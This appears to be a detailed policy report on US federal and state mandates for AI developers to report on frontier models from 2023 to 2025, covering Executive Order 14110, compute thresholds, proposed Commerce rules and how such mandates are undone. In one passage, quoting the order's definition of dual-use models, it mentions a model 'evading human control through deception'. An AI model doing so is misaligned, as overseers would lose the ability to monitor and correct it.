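# How US mandates to report on advanced AI were revoked, stalled or narrowed from 2023 to 2025, and what has lasted

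## What an AI reporting mandate is and how one can be undone

An AI reporting mandate legally requires a company to give a government body information about its AI systems, or to publish that information. The first US mandate aimed at the most powerful AI models was in an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. Over the next three years, federal agencies and state legislatures wrote several more. Some never took effect, some lasted only until the next president took office, and those that remain are mostly narrower state laws.

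These duties exist because governments know little about the most powerful AI systems unless the developers tell them. A company that trains a large model knows how much computing power it used, which dangerous abilities its testers found and how well it guards the finished model against theft, but outsiders can only guess. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, often has to infer the computing power used to train a model from its scores on standard tests, because the developer has published too little. When Epoch tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

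### Telling the government, telling the public, and promising to tell

Some mandates make companies report to officials in confidence. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, proposed quarterly reports on "dual-use foundation models", which it would have kept confidential. The term comes from the 2023 order and means broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. BIS said in the Federal Register (2024) that officials needed to know how many US companies were building such models, so that defence manufacturers could count on a supply. They needed test results because an unreliable model inside military equipment could injure or kill someone. They also wanted to know how companies protected the models from hackers, and whether testers had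 found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or discover software vulnerabilities.

Other mandates require companies to publish documents, usually a safety framework, which is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It lists publishing such a framework, often with redactions, among the measures that recur across them.

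In a confidential report, a company can tell BIS exactly how a model failed a bioweapons test, which should not be made public. But the public cannot see whether officials act on these reports or whether the reports have stopped. A published framework remains available even if the law requiring it is no longer in force, and researchers can hold the company to it, though they see only what the company left unredacted.

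A voluntary commitment creates no legal duty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish and follow safety frameworks. Of the companies later graded by an outside tracker cited by CSIS, only Anthropic scored above C. Voluntary arrangements can still produce information that mandates do not. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tests models from five leading developers before release, which goes further than a written report. It does this under voluntary agreements that either side can end.

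### Why computing power became the trigger

A mandate needs a way to identify the companies it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule for giving more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some measured quantity. For AI, that quantity has usually been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

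The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of the hardware, and people often mix the two up. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week (604,800 seconds) it performs

312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

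The 2023 order set its threshold for models at 10^26 operations. To reach that in a week, a developer would need about 530,000 A100s running at full speed, and more in practice because real clusters never run at full speed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Running at its theoretical peak, a cluster at that limit would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. The hardware duty therefore applied to anyone who owned a cluster that could train such a model quickly, whether or not they had started.

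Heim and Koessler give several reasons for choosing compute. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the duties governments have tied to compute into four groups: notifying the government before a large training run, describing physical security and cybersecurity, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests.

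Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Reporting duties suit that role because a developer whose harmless model crosses the compute threshold has to do little more than some paperwork.

Compute has also become a worse filter since 2024. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only "pre-training", the first and largest stage of training, because later adjustments usually added about 1 percent to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a shift towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and towards using more computing power while the model answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates the loophole with hypothetical numbers. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model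 that reasons at length or tries many answers. On those numbers, a developer could build the kind of model lawmakers had in mind while staying a hundredfold below the legal threshold. Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen.

The threshold may also catch too many models as hardware improves. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. State legislators have since added a second test, annual revenue above $500 million, which keeps the number of covered companies small.

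Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which models are above the reporting threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch's estimate was above it. Each developer calculates the compute figure that determines whether it must report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report.

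### What a mandate rests on, and what ends it

How hard a mandate is to remove depends mostly on the legal instrument that created it. An executive order, a written directive from the president, is the easiest to remove. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). The 2023 order's reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

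A later president can revoke such an order with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes an example, a small disclosure mandate. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. Revoking an order does not change the statute behind it, so a later president can order the reports again while the statute remains in force.

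Agencies can also write rules under powers that Congress has given them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, considers them, and then publishes a final rule, which generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. A proposed rule is not binding, and a new administration can stop it by taking no further action. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) records that every president from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden who took over from the other party froze unfinished rules within days. The freezes have typically spared rules that a statute or a court requires, and a court can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably, but neither safeguard gives much protection to a rule that only an executive order called for.

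Final rules are harder to undo. A valid one binds companies and courts as a statute does, according to a court ruling quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), and an agency that wants to repeal it generally has to go through notice and comment again. Congress can overturn a rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 if both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. The law then treats the rule as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same". Congress has only a short window to do this, but the next Congress gets a new window for rules finished in the last months of an outgoing administration.

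An interim final rule takes effect when the agency publishes it, before the public has commented. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, covered 116 economically major interim final rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025. In about 71 percent of them, the agency cited "good cause", a claim that asking for comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Agencies may also skip the comment stage for rules that involve military or foreign affairs, an exception relevant to export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* explains that a repeal has to follow the APA's procedure unless an exception applies, so an agency that made a rule without prior comment may be able to withdraw it the same way.

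Only a legislature can repeal a statute. Repealing a federal law takes another act of Congress, while a state law can be repealed only by that state's lawmakers, and no president can revoke it. Statutes are hard to pass, however, because a bill needs enough votes in the legislature and a signature before it becomes law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

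### Failure without repeal

A mandate can also stop working without being repealed or amended. One way is non-enforcement, in which an agency announces that it will not apply a rule. Courts usually leave that choice to the agency under the Supreme Court decision that Dowd summarises in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, although people with legal standing can still bring their own civil claims. Presidents can encourage non-enforcement across the government. An order titled "Ensuring Lawful Governance", quoted in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Directs Enforcement Resources to Align with Executive Orders*, directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing regulations that do not follow the best reading of a statute. Congress can get a similar result by forbidding an agency to spend money on enforcement.

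Not enforcing a reporting duty has nearly the same effect as repealing it. If officials stop asking for a report, few private parties could show that a company's failure to report had harmed them. However, a later administration can start enforcing the duty again without writing a new rule.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. In implied preemption, courts infer from the structure and purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to override state law. A draft House bill from June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), proposed express preemption.

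Whether the executive branch can preempt state AI laws without Congress is disputed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has fought every federal attempt to do so since December 2025. EPIC's argument is stronger for presidents than for agencies, because a federal regulation can preempt state law. Whether an agency can preempt state AI laws depends on whether Congress has given it the necessary power over AI.

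Judges can also stop a mandate. Under the APA, a court may vacate, or strike down, a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. An injunction leaves the text in place but forbids officials to enforce it, sometimes only while a lawsuit is pending. Laws that require companies to publish information invite First Amendment challenges, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech.

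Another way to undo a mandate is dilution, in which a bill passes only after its sponsors remove some of its duties. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so the law requires developers only to disclose whether they used any. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that became law stayed close to what the industry already did. A surviving law is therefore weak evidence that compulsion works, because it may have survived by requiring little that companies were not already doing.

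The main US mandates and proposed mandates of the period, by date:

- **October 2023:** Executive Order 14110, with confidential reports to the federal government on large models and computing clusters.
- **January 2024:** a proposed Commerce Department rule on the foreign customers of US cloud providers.
- **August 2024:** California's SB 1047, a bill with duties for developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors.
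- **September 2024:** the proposed BIS rule on quarterly reports.
- **January 2025:** the AI diffusion rule, an interim final rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights.
- **September 2025:** California's SB 53, a statute on published safety frameworks and incident reports.
- **December 2025:** New York's RAISE Act, a statute on the same model.
- **2026:** Illinois's SB 315, which adds mandatory third-party evaluation.

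## October 2023 to 2024: what the executive order made companies report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register printed it two days later. Most of its 36 pages gave instructions to government agencies, but section 4.2(a) also affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act to require information from them.

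### Who had to report, and on what

One duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. They had to tell the federal government about:

- any training under way or planned, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting it;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them;
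- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The order also required anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power. This applied regardless of how the cluster was used, so a cloud company that rented out processors and had never trained a model would have had to report too.

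The red-team clause did not at first require companies to run any tests. Biden had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state actors to get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen could truthfully answer that it had no results. Commerce might later have read the clause as requiring tests that followed NIST's guidance. But nothing in 4.2(a) set a score that a model had to reach or let officials delay a release.

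Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", with no stated interval. BIS proposed a quarterly schedule in September 2024 but never finalized it. The order did not require companies to publish anything.

### The interim thresholds

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Such tasks include helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting those abilities.

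To settle which models and clusters were covered, Biden told Commerce to set technical conditions, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep them up to date. Until it did, these thresholds applied:

| What | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
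| Computing clusters | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second |

At full speed, a cluster at the limit reaches the general threshold for models in about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 percent use, with processors spending part of their time waiting for data, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and needs

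10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^19 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days.

It would take roughly 320,000 A100 chips to build such a cluster.

A developer with a cluster half that size could have reached the same total in about 58 days without reporting the hardware, but would still have had to report the model. The hardware rule also applied only to clusters in a single data centre, so a company could have linked two sites that were each under the limit without reporting either.

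The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. About 320 A100s at 40 percent utilization would reach it in the same 29 days, and a university or start-up could rent that many. It is less clear which biological models the duty covered. Gene or protein sequences are hardly "broad data", so on a strict reading a model trained on them may not have been a dual-use foundation model. However, the interim clause applied to "any model" above the threshold.

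The clause's past tense was also a problem, because it covered a model that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount, while companies also had to report training they were only planning. Commerce could have fixed both problems when it set its own technical conditions.

### What companies had reported by January 2025

BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. It later explained in the Federal Register that it had sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note from the same day, summarises remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at a Stanford event. She said the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make companies disclose models trained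 with large amounts of computing power, along with their safety testing.

On 29 January the White House announced that agencies had completed all the order's 90-day tasks. Its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), says these included using the DPA to "compel" developers to report safety test results and large computing clusters. The survey was then three days old, so the fact sheet is evidence that the government had requested this information, but not that any developer had provided it. The trade publication Carrier Management (2024) reported the next day that the administration "will start implementing" the requirement.

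Evidence that companies had answered the survey came in autumn 2024. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had "collected information" through the survey, which its press release called a "pilot survey". BIS also proposed that companies whose answers were complete should not have to repeat them. Then, in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the Commerce Department announced that companies had told it about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they had. The announcement did not mention the ownership or protection of model weights.

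In these statements, officials did not say how many companies received or answered the survey. They also did not name any respondent, describe any test result, or say whether any company had refused or whether any answer had led the government to act. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, but that is not a count of respondents. The range is strangely wide for an agency that already had survey answers, though BIS may have been protecting the companies' confidentiality.

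Little is public about what companies reported, largely because of the law itself. Section 705 of the DPA, the legal basis for the survey, bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, told senators in July 2024 that BIS's surveys under the Act were "highly confidential and bespoke", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2024). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 2024 survey brought in detailed test data or only a few short paragraphs.

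It is also unclear which models the reported red-team results covered. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold was higher than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use". According to Epoch AI's figures, the first model to cross it was Grok-3, after the order had been revoked. The results companies had submitted by autumn 2024 therefore probably covered models below the threshold or models they had not yet released. BIS may have asked for more than the interim thresholds required, or companies may have volunteered more, but neither BIS nor the Commerce Department explained.

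### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Objections to the legal basis started within weeks. On 14 November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, filed a freedom-of-information request about the order, and it sued in January because Commerce had not replied. In its announcement of the lawsuit, Americans for Prosperity (2024) said that AI "is a reality, not an emergency". Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made the same point in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), which also reports that industry advocates opposed the reporting requirement.

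House Republicans took up the complaint in March 2024. *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, the House Oversight Committee majority's summary of a hearing, accuses Biden of inappropriately invoking "war-time emergency powers". The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee was divided over whether the order was an abuse of power. Neil Chilson, a critic of the order who testified before the House that month, accepted that the president could direct many of the order's information-gathering efforts, but objected to section 4.2 because it imposed new obligations on private companies (Chilson, 2024).

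The emergency argument is the weakest of these. The DPA lets the president act to secure critical components and technology for defence needs in "peacetime" as well as in a national emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long used section 705 for compulsory surveys of ordinary industries, and it tells selected companies on its website that they must respond. As early as 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". Section 4.2 does invoke a declared national emergency for its rules on the foreign customers of cloud companies, but those rules rested on a different statute.

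It is less clear whether the order regulated AI or only collected information. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) quotes a defender of the reporting duty who called it "an information gathering exercise" and denied that it was an approval process. The text of 4.2(a) supports that description. But Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Carrier Management that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to "meet that bar". The order set no such bar, and a defence-production law is not obviously meant to cover the safety of products sold to the public. Critics had some reason to suspect that the administration was collecting information to regulate later.

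Even the best-known legal defence of the reporting duty supports that suspicion. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, Bullock (2024) called BIS's proposed quarterly reporting rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models".

Section 705 of the DPA gives the president wide discretion to obtain information, but the information has to serve the purposes of the Act. It covers whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, explicitly including information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. "National defense" covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", as well as the protection of critical infrastructure.

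Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made the fullest case against the duty. She conceded that the words of section 705 could plausibly support reporting requirements, but argued that they have to be read with the rest of the Act, which exists to secure goods in short supply. Presidents have used it for minerals, pipelines, vaccines and ventilators. AI is not in short supply, and in her view the order was aimed at general social harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. She also thought Trump had stretched the Act to keep meat-processing plants open, and Biden to speed up baby formula production.

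Part of this argument relies on the wrong sections of the order. To show what the reporting duty was for, Mehra quotes passages about fraud, bias, displaced workers and labels for AI-generated content from sections 1 and 2, where Biden set out aims for the whole order. The stated purpose of section 4.2(a), which contains the duty, is to ensure and verify the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. That is close to the language of the DPA, although a president cannot bring a measure within a statute just by repeating its vocabulary.

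The point about shortages is also inconclusive, because officials may need a survey to learn whether there is a shortage. BIS gave that reason in 2024, when it said that counting the developers of advanced models would show whether the government needed to stimulate development. The Act has also been used for more than tangible goods, since BIS assessed the AI industry in 1994, according to Bullock. Mehra's own history of the statute describes how Congress widened "national defense" beyond military and atomic programmes to include energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001.

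Some parts of 4.2(a) are easier to defend than others. Questions about who owns large clusters, who is training large models and how well they guard the weights resemble BIS's usual surveys of industries that supply the military, which cover production, technology, research, investment and supply chains. A question about whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a biological weapon is less like those surveys. BIS argued that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use such models. The statutory definition includes "homeland security", which supports that argument, but a judge might have found the connection too loose.

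Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court ruling on another broad statute, in which the judges wanted a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the law it relied on. Most of the reasoning that could supply such a nexus for the reporting duty appeared in BIS's proposed rule, more than ten months after Biden signed the order.

The open-ended duration was also new. Bullock acknowledges that BIS's earlier industry surveys were mostly one-off exercises that ended in a written assessment, whereas Biden wanted reports to continue indefinitely. Bullock replies that nothing in the DPA forbids a continuous survey. The text seems to support this, since industry studies are only one of the uses that section 705 includes. But the long practice of one-off surveys is then a weaker precedent for the AI reporting duty than the duty's defenders suggested.

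Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it. She had no figures for the cost of reporting, but thought that paperwork and delayed products could make it significant. BIS estimated that its quarterly survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, about what two or three full-time employees work. Even ten times that would be small for companies that spend billions on computing. The political significance of AI is a better argument for applying the doctrine, but requiring companies to answer questions is a modest use of power compared with requiring them to change a product.

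The defenders therefore had the better case under the statute's wording for most of section 4.2(a), though the requirement to report red-team results was the part most open to challenge. The two sides disagreed less than the talk of wartime powers suggested. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so she was partly objecting to how Biden had justified the reporting requirement.

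No court ruled on the question before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Bullock had expected this, because a challenge would probably have had to come from a covered AI company, and the leading ones had not objected to mandatory reporting in principle. The duty also depended on Congress. Kendler warned the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony that BIS's authority under the DPA to study US industries would expire unless lawmakers renewed it before 30 September 2025.

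## 2024: two Commerce Department rules proposed and never finished

In January 2024, BIS sent AI developers a one-time survey. To make reporting routine, it published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 under regulation identifier number (RIN) 0694-AJ55. It had proposed another rule that January, RIN 0694-AJ35, which would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who were training powerful models. Neither rule was final when President Biden left office.

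### The quarterly reporting rule

The September proposal, as printed in the Federal Register, applied to "covered US persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, anyone physically in the United States, and any organisation set up under US law, including its foreign branches. Organisations included universities and non-profit laboratories as well as companies. The duty would still have applied to an American developer that trained its model in a data centre abroad. However, a foreign subsidiary appears to have been outside the definition, because it is organised under another country's law.

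A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring, building or coming into possession of a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. Models trained mainly on biological data had a lower threshold, and BIS planned a separate survey for them.

BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could have halved its total by counting the pair as one. The draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but did not say whether a developer had to add the stages together. A company that used 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and the same again on reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run exceeded the reporting threshold.

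BIS kept the 2023 order's speed threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. A cluster with 200-gigabit links therefore counted under the order but not under the draft. The draft also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so it might have covered companies that linked two smaller sites. BIS explained neither change. It wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions, but then asked for comments on "updated" ones.

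Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A developer planning a training run for August would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because that notice covered everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, with no deadline for sending them, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. Each time BIS found the answers incomplete, the developer would have had 14 days to resubmit them. If BIS only wanted an earlier reply clarified, the developer would have had seven days to respond, though it could have asked for longer.

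The first notice was little more than an announcement, so BIS would have got most of its information from the answers to its follow-up questions. BIS had to ask about the subjects listed in the order, such as red-team results and the protection of model weights, and could ask about other matters too. The draft did not let BIS delay a training run while it waited for answers.

After reporting one large training run, a developer would have had to confirm every quarter that it had nothing new to report. It could have stopped only after seven such confirmations in a row, which would have taken almost two years.

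BIS promised to keep the answers confidential under section 705 of the DPA, as it does with its other industry surveys. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Rivals could have learned from a leak when a company planned its next big model, and foreign spies could have learned where its computers were.

The draft set no penalties of its own, but the DPA makes it a crime to wilfully withhold information required under section 705, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would have been too small to matter to a large AI company, so any deterrent would have come from the threat of prosecution.

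BIS estimated that the reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split evenly among 15 companies, the most BIS expected to cover, that would be about 333 hours a year each, or 83 hours a quarter.

### What commenters wanted BIS to change

The public had 30 days to respond. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, worried about the burden on companies. It argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the costs of reporting minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters (*Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*).

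BIS's estimate supports the Center for AI Policy, since 333 hours a year is little for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations. But BIS did not show how it reached 5,000 hours, and it set no fixed limit on its follow-up questions. Even the Center for AI Policy asked BIS to describe more clearly what companies had to submit. Annual reports would have saved some work, but BIS would often have learned of a training run only after it had started or even finished.

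Even quarterly reports could come late. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a run in May would not have had to report it until 15 July. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened. Its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) also asked BIS to adjust the schedule to the usual length of large training runs.

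Other supporters of the rule worried that BIS would have to rely solely on what companies told it. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report to the government, a registry of large collections of chips, and wider quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-team results. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also recommended a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. Such a channel would have helped most with red-team results, because outsiders may notice a new data centre but cannot see a test that a company doesn't report.

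Using compute as the trigger also drew criticism. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds. The Center for AI Policy accepted compute as an interim measure that BIS should keep revising. BIS had promised such revisions, so the two sides differed mainly over whether an imperfect threshold was good enough to start with.

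Omaar also wanted BIS to adjust the duties for open-source models so that the rule would not disadvantage them. Some of the questions were poorly suited to these models. A developer that has published its weights cannot say who possesses them and has little reason to describe how it guards them. It could still have reported its training plans and test results, so changing the questions made more sense than exempting these models.

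### The cloud rule

The January proposal was meant to reach foreign developers through the American companies that rent them computers. It applied to providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means processors, storage and networks that customers rent to run their own software. US companies that resell these services counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers did not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was mainly meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. Most of it had little to do with AI. Every provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Providers would then have had to verify the identity of foreign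 customers and of foreigners who controlled an account or owned at least 25 percent of the customer. They would also have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certify their procedures to Commerce every year.

The rule would also have let Commerce tell providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign customer, or for customers in a country where it found significant abuse. A provider with a strong programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the reports on AI training.

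Those reports were due within 15 days after a provider learned of a deal that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A provider that deliberately avoided the facts counted as knowing them. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the start-up will use the credits to train such a model. Foreign resellers had the same 15 days to report to their American supplier, which had to send the report to Commerce within 30 days of the deal.

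Each report had to identify the customer, estimate the number of operations, give the start and end dates of the run and describe the chips. It also had to explain how the customer protected the model's weights and list any serious security breaches in the previous four years. Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic because a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents but would have to ask about past breaches. Some of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models, so a foreign developer could have had to give those details to a competitor.

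The draft did not say how large a model had to be to be covered. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions later through interpretive rules, which do not require a comment period. This would have let the department update the conditions as the technology changed, but companies had to comment on the proposed duty without knowing which customers it would cover.

Commerce was also unsure how many companies the rule would affect, and estimated between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure included every US telecommunications reseller in the census data, although Commerce conceded that most of them probably did not resell cloud computing. Its estimate of the annual cost therefore ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million. Handling reports on AI training and paperwork from foreign resellers made up about 9 percent of both the low and high estimates. Penalties were much heavier than under the DPA.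 A civil penalty could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Whether identity checks would work

In September 2021, Commerce had asked for early comments on the identity checks and received 21. Many supported record-keeping, but some warned that skilled hackers would get past the checks. Others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepted the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective.

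In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and Dohmen called the draft's identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they recommended delaying the AI reporting requirement until the United States had persuaded its allies to adopt matching rules.

That was probably the most useful advice Commerce received on the AI reports. Identity checks will always miss some hackers, because a hacker needs only a few servers and can rent them under a stolen identity. Training a very large model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so a provider can hardly overlook a customer doing it. The greater danger is that the developer goes to a provider in another country, which an American rule cannot prevent by itself.

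### Why the cloud rule did not depend on the 2023 order

Unlike the reporting rule, the cloud rule drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. In April 2015, President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to write the identity rules (Arnold & Porter, *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS*, 2024).

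Biden's national cybersecurity strategy made the project a priority, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of government cyber policies. His 2023 order then added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. He told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that he was using the same emergency powers.

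After Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, his own 2021 order still required Commerce to write rules on identity checks and on cutting off abusive customers. The national emergency over malicious cyber activity also continued, and Trump renewed it in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). Commerce could therefore have finished most of the cloud rule without a new instruction from the president.

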